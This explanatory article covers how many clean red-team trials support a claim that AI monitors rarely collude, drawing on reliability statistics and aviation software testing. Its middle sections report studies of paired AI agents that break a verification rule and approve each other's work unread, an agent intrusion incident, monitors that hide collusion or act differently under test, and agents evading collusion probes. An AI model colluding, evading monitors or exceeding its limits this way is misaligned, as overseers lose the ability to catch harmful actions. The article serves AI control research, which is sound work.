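# How many red-team trials show that AI monitors rarely collude

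## What the claim says and what a run of clean trials shows

Companies now use AI models as agents that write and run code, change files and send messages on their own, often for hours, with nobody watching each step. A common safeguard is a second AI model, the *monitor*, which reads what the agent does and flags or blocks harmful actions. Researchers in AI control, the field that studies such safeguards, plan for the possibility that the agent is working against the people who deployed it.

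A smaller, weaker model is easier to trust as a monitor, but it may be unable to judge some of what a capable agent does. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues, 2026) describes the appeal and the danger of using a second copy of the agent's model instead. The copy is as capable as the agent, but it also has the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), so whatever leads the agent to misbehave may also lead the monitor to ignore the misbehavior. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that language models rated their own output above other text, and some automated audits already use models from one family as both auditor and audited.

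*Collusion* means cooperation between AI models against the instructions or interests of the people they work for. The most important case here is a monitor that knowingly approves another model's harmful action. The two models don't need a secret signal. Rivera and colleagues count it as collusion if the monitor recognises the misbehaviour and reports it as acceptable.

Agents can also come to collude without shared aims. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) begins with an incident of July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during an internal test coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed them. The paper then studies a much milder case, in which two agents running the same model check each other's work over ten rounds and are told to accept a piece of work only after reading its complete log. The log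 is too long to send, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But the other agent's work is correct in 87% of rounds, and after each round the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct. A correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and following the rule earns 1.3. The agents remember these results and gradually start to approve each other's work without reading the log. Neither sets out to deceive anyone, and the incentive to accept blindly grows as the agents get better at their work. This is collusion only in the broad sense, since neither agent knows of any harm it is letting through.

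A developer who worries about collusion can use a *red team*, people or models whose job is to make a system fail during testing, to try to get harmful actions past the monitor. Suppose the red team tries 300 times and the monitor catches every attempt. The developer would like to say that the agent and its monitor rarely collude. How strong a claim do the 300 trials support?

### Honest misses and the pass rate

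A harmful action can get past a monitor because the monitor deliberately lets it through, or because the monitor checks it and misses the problem. The second happens often. In one of their tests, Rivera and colleagues found that unmodified models, which were not colluding, missed 71–79% of the sabotaged items because the items were hard.

From the outside the two look the same, and so does the damage. It therefore makes sense to measure the *pass rate* first: the probability that a harmful action, attempted under stated conditions, gets past the monitor for whatever reason. Its relation to collusion is simple:

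$$\text{pass rate} = \text{rate of honest misses} + \text{rate of collusion}$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so any upper bound on the pass rate is also an upper bound on the rate of collusion under the same conditions. The developer can therefore support a claim about collusion without finding out why the monitor acted as it did. But this only works while the pass rate is low. If 40 of 1,000 attempts get through, collusion may account for all 40 or for none, and somebody has to go through the monitor's reasoning case by case to find out.

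A *trial* is one independent attempt, which ends with the monitor either catching the action or passing it. Red teams often run a *campaign*, a series of attempts in which each builds on the results of the last. A campaign counts as one trial however long it is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives the example of an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the one before, which together make one trial. A second trial must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur considers counting the probes separately the most likely way for an evaluator to make the result look better than it is. A test in which no trial fails gives a *clean result*.

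"Rarely collude" omits nearly all the details needed to check the developer's claim, but the developer can state them using these terms. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a model from customer support, in which a given version of the service is accepted for conversations about billing disputes only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. The equivalent claim for a monitor would be that, at 95% confidence, a stated version of the monitor passes fewer than 1 in 100 of the harmful actions of a stated kind that a stated version of the agent attempts under stated conditions.

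### The bound from zero failures

If the pass rate is *p* on every trial, the monitor catches a single attempt with probability 1 − *p* and *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a pass rate of 5%, the monitor would catch all of 100 attempts only 0.6% of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. At a pass rate of 1%, it would catch them all 37% of the time, so a clean result gives the developer little evidence against that rate.

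The usual convention is to draw the line at the pass rate for which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This *p* is the 95% *upper confidence bound*, which is 2.95% for 100 clean trials. If the pass rate were any higher, 100 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The bound can be approximated without a calculator. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this in a medical journal in 1983 as the *rule of three*. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting new keyhole operations with no complications. Eypasch calculated the bounds for published series in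 which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and they ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. The approximation is close even for small tests. For 20 patients it gives 15%, against an exact figure of 14%.

Standard statistical methods can mislead when a run of trials has no failures. The interval that most textbooks teach, the observed proportion plus or minus about two standard errors, has zero width when the observed proportion is zero, so even 10 clean trials would seem to prove that the pass rate is exactly zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that such approximate methods can't be applied when no adverse event occurs, and that clinical studies commonly omit the interval. Software can also report an upper bound that is too high for the stated confidence. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error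 at each end, but with zero failures nothing can lie below the lower end, so the interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. For 100 clean trials, its upper end is 3.6%, compared with 2.95% at 95% confidence. Two laboratories could therefore report different bounds from identical results.

Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of trials needed to bring the upper bound down to a given pass rate. The table lists these numbers. Its last column is for a test in which exactly one trial fails.

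| Pass rate to rule out | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence | Trials with one failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 474,385 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 4,743,863 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 54% more trials, but lowering the claimed rate by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. If each trial takes ten minutes of machine time, the trials in the top left cell take about two days and the three million in the bottom left cell take 57 years. With enough money, a red team could shorten the 57 years by running machines in parallel, but it would still have to think of three million attempts that are independent of one another.

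### When a trial fails

Once a failure turns up, the formula above no longer applies. The general method comes from Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*. If *k* of *n* trials fail, the upper bound is the pass rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur with a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

When *k* = 0, only the first term of the sum remains, which is the zero-failure formula. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army report on reliability testing, uses the method to plan tests. The planner fixes the number of failures to allow, then finds the smallest *n* for which the sum is 5% or less at the failure rate to be ruled out. For a failure rate of 10%, the report gives 29 trials with no failures or 46 with one. For 1%, it gives 299 and 473.

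So one failure costs 174 extra trials. Without them, a developer with one failure in 299 can only claim a pass rate below 1.6%.

The developer has to decide how many failures to allow before the test begins. Running 299 trials and continuing to 473 if one fails gives the developer two chances to get a favourable result from a monitor that doesn't deserve it. If the true pass rate is exactly 1%, the first 299 trials are all clean 5.0% of the time, and another 2.6% of the time they include one failure and the next 174 include none. The chance of a false claim is then 7.6%, even though the stated confidence is still 95%.

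A larger test that allows one failure is less likely to reject a good monitor. A monitor with a true pass rate of 1 in 1,000, which is much better than the claim requires, gets through 299 trials without a failure only 74% of the time. In a test of 473 trials that allows one failure, the same monitor succeeds 92% of the time. A developer who can run the larger test should probably prefer it, and it also reduces the temptation to explain away a single failure.

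Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound exact because its error rate never exceeds the stated one when its assumptions hold. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some regulators insist on exact intervals for this reason. Because failures come in whole numbers, a test can rarely match its stated error rate exactly, and the exact method always errs on the side of caution. In one of Collins's examples, a test with a nominal error rate of 10% has a real one of 7.55%. That extra caution seems reasonable for a claim about safety, and it is slight when there are no failures. With zero failures in 299 trials, the real error rate is 4.95%, against a nominal 5%.

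### From one attempt to many

A pass rate of 1% sounds low, but it describes a single attempt. An agent in use may make many. Over *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With *p* = 1% and *N* = 100, this comes to 63%. A developer with 299 clean trials has therefore ruled out very little about a deployment in which the agent tries a hundred times. For the same reason, Zhao distinguishes the chance of failure on the next demand from the chance of getting through the next *N* demands without a failure. The people relying on the system often care about the second.

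Suppose the developer wants the chance of any pass in 100 attempts to be at most 5%. Then (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup> must be at least 0.95, so the pass rate *p* can be at most about 1 in 1,950. Putting the 95% upper bound there takes 5,841 clean trials, almost twenty times as many as the 299. However many harmful attempts the developer expects in use, the test needs about 58 clean trials for each one, because ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.95 is 58.4. For 1,000 attempts, it would need 58,404.

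*N* counts only harmful attempts. If an agent takes a million actions in a month and one in ten thousand is an attempt at harm, *N* is 100 for that month. Trials of the monitor measure how often attempts succeed, but they can't measure how often the agent would make them, because the red team makes the attempts itself.

The calculation also assumes that the developer does nothing when the monitor catches a harmful action. At a 1% pass rate, the monitor would catch about 99 of 100 attempts, and few developers would keep an agent running through that many catches. If the developer permanently withdraws the agent after the first catch, a harmful action gets through only if the first attempt succeeds, which has a 1% chance. If the developer waits for the tenth catch, the chance is 9.6%. The same 299 trials therefore support a far stronger claim about the whole system when the developer acts on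 catches. But monitors also flag harmless actions, and a developer who has seen many false alarms may be slow to take the next flag seriously, so the benefit depends on how well the developer investigates flags.

### What the 95% refers to

Clopper and Pearson defined confidence as how often a method gives a correct statement over repeated samples. The 95% in "below 1%, at 95% confidence" therefore describes the procedure. Reading it as a 95% probability that a particular monitor's pass rate is below 1% requires further assumptions.

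As an extreme example, suppose 10,000 monitors each have a true pass rate of 2%, and each is given 299 trials. About 24 will come through clean by luck. Each clean run yields the claim, at 95% confidence, that the monitor's pass rate is below 1%, and all 24 claims are false. The procedure still meets its specification, because it produces a false claim in only 0.24% of the tests, well under the 5% it allows. But if only the clean results are published, every claim a reader sees is false. If the 10,000 monitors all had a pass rate of 0.1% instead, about 7,400 would come through clean, and their published results would look the same as the 24 false ones, but every claim would be true.

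To turn the certificate into a probability that this particular monitor is safe, a reader needs a prior, which is a view, formed before the test, of what monitors are like. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should explicitly include such knowledge in the calculation, and warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

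The same gap occurs within a single company. If a developer tries 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true pass rate of exactly 1%, and gives each 299 trials, there is a 64% chance that at least one version has a clean run. If the developer ships that version and reports only its result, the stated 95% confidence no longer holds. The developer should report the number of versions tried and the number of tests abandoned alongside the bound.

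Even specialists mix up the two percentages in such a statement. The body of Collins's report calculates that showing 90% reliability with 95% confidence takes 29 clean trials. Its summary swaps the percentages and gives 29 trials for 95% reliability with 90% confidence, which would take 45.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Zhao lists the conditions under which outcomes of this kind behave like coin tosses: the tests are independent draws from the conditions of use, the system stays fixed and starts fresh each time, and the judge, whether a person or a program, correctly identifies failures. Adding trials narrows the bound if these conditions hold, but does not fix a condition that fails.

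Trials are not independent when they share a template, an attacker or a leftover memory. Each then partly repeats the evidence of the others, so the effective number of trials is smaller than *n*. The *judge* is the person, program or model that scores each trial. It can err in either direction, but the dangerous error is scoring a pass as a catch, because that records a failed test as a clean one.

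Showing that tests match actual use is harder for a red team than for most kinds of testing. Zhao separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system fails. Testers looking for faults pick suspicious cases on purpose, but estimating a failure rate requires cases in the proportions in which they occur in use. Zhao cites a study of large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each appeared, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults would hardly make the software more reliable, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years would do ten times as much good.

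Red teams look for failures, so a developer can reasonably argue that the bound is conservative: if skilled people trying hard got nothing past the monitor, an agent that tries less hard should do worse. This argument assumes that the red team's attempts cover the ones the agent would make. Kaur shows mathematically why some assumption is needed. A clean result bounds the failure rate over the mix of situations in the test. If failures happen only in a situation that almost never arises in the test but arises all the time in use, the test can come out clean while the system fails nearly every time in use. Without an argument that connects the two mixes, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

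This matters in practice for collusion because an AI model, unlike a faulty valve, may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A monitor that covers for its copy only when it believes nobody is checking would show no collusion in any trial it recognised as a test. More trials of the same kind would then lower the calculated bound without changing the real pass rate.

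The last condition is that the system in use is the one that was tested. Zhao counts the model's weights, its standing instructions, its filters and the way requests reach it as parts of the system, and cites a study that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. A change to the agent matters as much as a change to the monitor, because the pass rate was measured on the two together. Repairs matter too. If trial 212 fails and the developer retrains the monitor to catch that kind of action, the retrained monitor is probably better, but the 211 clean trials tested the old monitor, so the count for the new one starts at zero.

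## Collusion measured between paired AI agents

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports the experiment in which the two agents stopped reading each other's logs. The experiment measured how often AI models that check each other collude. The rate was high, but a developer can't assume the same rate for a monitor that faces a harmful action.

### A rule that costs points

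In each of the ten rounds, each agent first does its own task, which is checking whether a piece of code meets its specification, extracting records, or searching a database. Each agent then sends its partner five messages of at most 200 characters each, and accepts or rejects the partner's work. Luo and colleagues, who reused the environment, put the typical log at 3,000 to 17,000 characters, so the five messages can hold at most a third of a typical log.

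Both agents receive the 10 points for a correct verdict, so a round yields 0, 10 or 20 points. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reprints the agents' instructions, which tell them to maximise their total reward while complying with the rule on verdicts. After each round, the agents write a private note, which stays in their memory.

A round counts as collusive if both agents accept, because neither can have received a complete log. Shi, Zhang and Yang tested ten models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The agents colluded at least once in 93.6% of the ten-round sequences. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports in *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują* that 66% of all rounds were collusive and that collusion became the norm in 79% of sequences.

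Collusion rates varied widely between models. Luo and colleagues rescored the released data on ten sequences per model and found collusion in 14% of rounds for Gemma 4 31B and 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of its own tasks than any other model but still colluded in 82% of rounds. The models also colluded in different ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of cases, Rzeczpospolita reports, while in 68% of cases the two Claude Opus 4.6 agents each decided separately to ignore the rule.

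When the researchers switched to rewarding the agents for accepting work, whether or not it was correct, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. The newspaper's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by the larger aim of judging the work correctly. Perhaps rewarding approval directly also made the conflict with the rule more obvious. Developers can't assume that a stronger reward for approval produces more collusion.

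Luo and colleagues also calculated how large a penalty for approving bad work would have to be. Suppose that accepting correct work earns 1 point and accepting faulty work costs 1 + λ, while rejecting earns 1 point if the work is faulty and costs 1 if it is correct. If a share *p* of the work is correct, an agent that hasn't seen the log does better by accepting whenever

$$\lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

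The extra penalty λ has to exceed 11.4 points to make rejecting worthwhile at 87% correct, and 196 points at 99%. Nearly everything an agent does in ordinary use is harmless, so a monitor that learns from feedback on its verdicts and often can't see the evidence it needs would have a much stronger incentive to approve than the agents in this experiment.

### Why 66% is not a pass rate

The experiment involves no attempt to do harm, and an unworkable rule, feedback and memory together push the agents to accept. Cahyono removed these conditions one at a time, using three models and a version of the game with only code tasks and two messages per agent.

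Pairs that never received a reward did not collude in any of 450 rounds. Cahyono also saved the histories of 45 pairs that had begun to collude under the reward, then resumed them with a notice that the reward had stopped. They kept colluding in 56%, 100% and 97% of rounds, depending on the model. Wiping both agents' memories reduced all three figures to zero. How often the same models colluded therefore depended on their history and how much of it remained in memory.

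Cahyono's test closest to a monitor's situation let the agents send complete logs and then made one agent's work faulty. The colluding agents read the logs and accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45, 0 of 45 and 2 of 45 cases. They had been taking a shortcut, and stopped when they no longer needed to. This is reassuring, but the numbers are small. By the zero-failure bound, 45 trials with no failures are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6.4%. Those 45 trials came from only 15 pairs, and counting each pair as one trial raises the bound to 18%. The agents also had no reason to want the faulty work to pass, whereas a monitor that shares an aim with the agent it watches would.

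Once the habit had formed in the experiment, an agent's approval carried no useful information about quality. Luo and colleagues ran one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, on ten sequences with the message limit in place. Their percentages work out to 200 verdicts, in which the agents accepted 21 of 26 faulty pieces of work (81%) and 124 of 174 correct ones (71%). A monitor that fell into the same habit would pass harmful actions about as readily as harmless ones, even if it had no sympathy for the agent.

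Luo and colleagues also trained the same model to base its verdicts on evidence, which reduced collusion on those ten sequences from 65% of rounds to 1%. The experiment shows that collusion can be common under some incentives, but it does not measure the rate for a different model, memory or task, or for a monitor that reads complete logs and looks for sabotage.

### Deciding whether collusion occurred

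In the paired-agent experiment, a program can judge each trial because it only has to check whether the log arrived and what the verdicts were. Even this check makes mistakes, because Luo and colleagues' program looked for a word-for-word copy of the log. When they lifted the message limit, 36% of the trained model's acceptances that the program counted as unsupported had followed a complete log with slightly different formatting.

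Showing that a monitor colluded requires evidence that it approved a harmful action and knew the action was harmful. *Colosseum* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing groups of agents, requires evidence of a collusive action because agents may discuss colluding and never do it. Monitors present the opposite difficulty. A monitor's approval is on record, but it may not have discussed the approval with anyone, and an honest mistake would leave the same record.

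The agents in the paired experiment made little effort to hide their collusion. Among 100 agents running Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without a log. Cahyono added an auditor who asked agents running GPT-6-Luna whether the log had arrived. The colluding agents never lied in 60 answers, even though their partner lost 10 points when they truthfully said "no". They had accepted the work in 50 of those cases. An investigator could find this kind of collusion by reading the notes or asking the agents.

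### Looking for concealed collusion

In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested how well detectors find collusion that agents try to hide. In their benchmark, a committee of three to eight agents discusses a case for four rounds and then votes between two options, one of which the evidence supports. In 1,000 of the discussions, some members had a secret instruction to steer the vote to the other option without anyone noticing, and they succeeded in 412 of them.

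Another 1,900 discussions contain no collusion, but many resemble it because members coordinate honestly in private, openly favour the wrong option, or receive the secret instruction and refuse it. Qwen3-14B plays every member. A further 1,476 discussions repeat the design with a board that reviews code changes.

Some detectors are language models that read the public discussion. Others are *probes*, small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. Earlier tests had suggested that probes detected collusion almost perfectly. Mohsin and Rahman found three pitfalls behind such results, and a control for each.

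If a test scores a discussion after the vote, the outcome reveals the collusion. A rule that only checks whether anybody voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.990. (AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random colluding case as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The same rule detects nothing before the vote. Scoring every attempt, successful or not, before the outcome is known controls for this.

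The next pitfall is that a probe could succeed by recognising the secret instruction, because in the earlier tests every colluder had received one and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman therefore included agents that received the instruction and refused. A published probe design could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). They then trained a stronger probe with refusers among its examples of honest agents. It separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. The probe also flagged 59% of the groups that had the instruction and never acted on it. To control for this, researchers can include refusers and repeat the test with the instruction removed.

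The last one affects comparisons between probes and detectors that read text. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote, so there was nothing for a text detector to find. As a control, Mohsin and Rahman built the best detector they could from public positions, to measure how much collusion can be detected from the public record.

The table shows what the detectors caught before the vote in the committee discussions, with the alarm set to go off in 1% of honest discussions.

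| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that looks for votes | 0% |
| Best reader of public positions | 5% |
| Published probe design | 6% |
| Language models reading the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Probe trained only on agents' own choices | 19% |
| The same probe with extra honest examples | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% |

The 86% detection rate mostly reflects the collusive instruction, which may not exist in real use. The 19% rate is more informative because that probe learned from agents that all had the same instruction and could join or refuse, so it could learn only from their decision. Mohsin and Rahman then added discussions without a collusive instruction as further examples of honest behaviour. This raised detection to 45%, or 24% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but the improved probe may again respond partly to the instruction. Adding more examples of agents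 that joined made little difference.

A 45% detection rate with 1% false alarms is less useful when collusion is rare. If 100 of 10,000 discussions were collusive, the probe would catch 45 of them and also flag 99 honest ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms would be real.

A copy of a model that shares the original's aim needs no instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman simulated this by fine-tuning a collusive goal into the weights of some agents. With the threshold unchanged, the probe trained on choices flagged 14% of the discussions that contained these agents and none of the controls. The probe trained with refusers flagged all of them, but also 21–28% of the controls. Both probes ranked the altered agents well above the others, so a better threshold might help. One of the probes did no better than guessing on the data released by Shi, Zhang and Yang. A classifier that only counts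 words reached an AUROC of 0.89 on the same data, because those agents colluded openly.

### Correcting the bound for an imperfect judge

All of this matters for the statistics because it affects how many failures the judge misses.

Let *p* be the true failure rate and *s* the share of real failures that the judge recognises, also known as its sensitivity. For a trial to enter the record as a failure, the monitor has to fail and the judge has to notice, which happens with probability *ps*. The chance that *n* independent trials all look clean is therefore (1 − *ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5%, as for a perfect judge, gives

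$$(1-ps)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s} \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

So the developer takes the ordinary bound and divides it by *s*.

| Share of failures recognised | Bound after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 0.8 | 1.24% | 373 |
| 0.3 | 3.31% | 998 |

If the judge recognises 80% of failures, the developer needs about a quarter more trials, which is tolerable. If it recognises only 30%, a test that seemed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 has only ruled out a rate of about 1 in 30. If it can't recognise a certain kind of failure at all, *s* is zero for that kind and no number of trials gives a bound.

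Veterinary scientists have the same problem when they want to show that a country is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives the chance of detecting an infection as 1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is now the share of infected animals or herds, *s* the sensitivity of the test and *n* the number sampled. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* applies this formula to a viral disease of cattle. If 3.5% of herds are infected and the blood test has 80% sensitivity, a country has to sample 106 herds to have a 95% chance of detecting the infection.

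The same blood test shows that *s* can be lower in the field than in the laboratory. Its sensitivity was 83% in experiments and 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, though it was 75–80% in later field trials. If the true figure were 59%, a clean result from 106 herds would rule out only rates of 4.7% or higher, and the country would need to test 144 herds to rule out a rate of 3.5%.

The formula ignores false alarms. Meletis and colleagues explain why this is usually acceptable: when a disease is rare, veterinarians investigate every positive result until they have confirmed it or shown it to be false. A red team can do the same with every trial that the judge marks as a failure. If there are too many to investigate, it needs the relation that Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use for language models as judges. With a false-alarm rate *f*, the failure rate that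 the judge reports is

$$q = f + (s-f)\,p$$

For *s* = 0.8, *f* = 2% and a true rate of 1%, the judge flags 2.78% of cases as failures, and about 70% of those flags are false. Feng and colleagues estimate *s* and *f* from a small set of human-labelled cases, then make the test stricter to allow for uncertainty in both estimates. For rare failures, investigating each flag seems better, since a small error in *f* can be as large as the rate the developer is trying to measure.

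### Measuring how much the judge misses

The direct way to measure *s* is to plant failures and count how many the judge recognises. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with records of a simulated customer-support agent, placing one fault of a known kind in each of 300 correct runs. A judge told to check every step found 86% of the faults and raised no false alarms in 100 runs without faults. It found every fault of four kinds, but only 18% of the cases in which the agent's reply contained an invented promise. If all of a monitor's real failures were this hard for its judge to recognise, 300 trials with no detected failures would give an upper bound of 5.5% on the failure rate. It is therefore safer to measure *s* for each kind of failure and use the lowest value that matters for the claim.

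A judge can also get credit for flagging faults by luck. Mohammadi showed a second judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four kinds of fault changed neither, yet the judge flagged 34–76% of them, depending on the kind, because it flagged the matching clean runs equally often. Investigating a lucky flag does uncover a real failure, as a random inspection could. But how often the judge flagged runs varied with the scenario, and on newer software the same judge flagged only 20–26% of these faults. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on matching clean runs from the rate on faulty runs, which leaves zero for these faults.

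The estimate of *s* also has a margin of error. If a judge recognises 24 of 30 planted failures, the estimate is 0.8, but the true value could well be lower. To keep 95% confidence overall, a developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for *s* and 2.5% for the trials. The lower limit for *s* is then 0.61, and the bound after 300 clean trials is 2.0%, compared with 1.24% if *s* were known to be exactly 0.8. Planting more failures to narrow this margin probably takes less work than running hundreds of extra trials.

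For concealed collusion, *s* may be much lower than planted failures suggest. Testers can plant only failures they have thought of. If they instruct a monitor to collude, the judge may respond to traces of the instruction, as the probes did. Colluding models also have an incentive to hide evidence from the judge. In Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark, the share of attempts the probe caught fell from 87% to 55% when agents knew about it and had instructions to evade it.

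The developer can avoid much of this by scoring whether the monitor passed a harmful action, regardless of motive. When the red team makes the attempts, it already knows which actions are harmful, so a program can check them against the monitor's recorded verdicts, with *s* close to 1. The low values of *s* apply when agents choose their own actions and the judge has to recognise from a transcript that an action was harmful, or that a monitor let it through on purpose.

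## Flight-control software and the billion-hour requirement

Even with a perfect judge, the number of trials limits how strong a claim a clean result can support. Aviation engineers faced this limit around 1990, when airliners were adopting software flight controls. They couldn't test the software long enough to show that it was as reliable as an aircraft needs, so they looked for other ways to support the claim. A developer with a few thousand clean trials of an AI monitor will probably be tempted to use the same methods.

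### One failure in a billion hours

The requirement applies to failures that could cause a crash. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems combined. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, any one of them may occur at most once in a billion flight hours.

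The billion-hour requirement is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But by the zero-failure bound, showing a rate this low with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine.

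*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, uses a slightly stricter requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails once in 10 billion hours on average. The paper calculates how long a test would have to run, on average, before the first failure.

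| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short, because one failure is little evidence. If engineers set the test so that it rejects a good system only 5% of the time, a system ten times worse than required still passes more than half the time. To cut the worse system's chance of passing to 1%, they have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

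Tests of monitors can be sped up more than tests of flight software. Flight software handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test can hardly run faster than a real flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month in use, and a test could process each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. A monitor rarely faces harmful actions in use, but a red team can present them one after another. The cost of each trial and the supply of independent attempts then limit how many trials the red team can run.

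Engineers also hoped to save time by repairing each fault they found and extrapolating from the improvement. A developer who retrains a monitor after every failure might also want to extrapolate instead of restarting the count at zero. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so later repairs take longer to reach and improve reliability less. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, the average time between failures became 3.6 times as long while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run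 without failures can show that it didn't.

### What a clean period predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what somebody should expect after seeing a system run for a time *t*<sub>0</sub> without failing. Suppose failures occur at random at an unknown constant rate λ. The chance of a clean period of length *t*<sub>0</sub> is then *e*<sup>−λ*t*<sub>0</sub></sup>. An observer with no idea of the rate might treat all values of λ as equally likely. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's belief after the clean period is proportional to that chance, and scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives the density *t*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−λ*t*<sub>0</sub></sup>. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time *t* over this belief gives

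$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0\, e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

When *t* = *t*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is one half. An observer who has seen 1,000 failure-free hours should therefore give even odds on another 1,000, and must see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

The same holds for red-team trials. If every pass rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand (a *uniform prior*), a monitor that has passed all *n* trials so far has a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) of passing the next *m*. A monitor that has caught all 300 attempts so far therefore has only about an even chance of catching the next 300. The chance that it fails the very next trial is 1/(*n* + 2), or about 1 in 3,000 after 3,000 passes.

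Littlewood and Strigini admit that such complete ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers know something about how a system was built. So they asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to accept a system after a short test. In their example, the system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The observer must give the system a 46% chance before the test in one of their solutions and almost 50% in the other, so the test barely raises the observer's confidence.

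### Separately written programs that fail together

A very low failure rate can also come from multiplying two higher ones. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input only once in a million. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Butler and Finelli show that this seems to promise a great deal. If three programs each fail once in a million runs, at least two fail together in about 3 runs per trillion, a rate that nobody has to test for directly. Language models have made extra versions easy to produce, and people have begun to experiment with them again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

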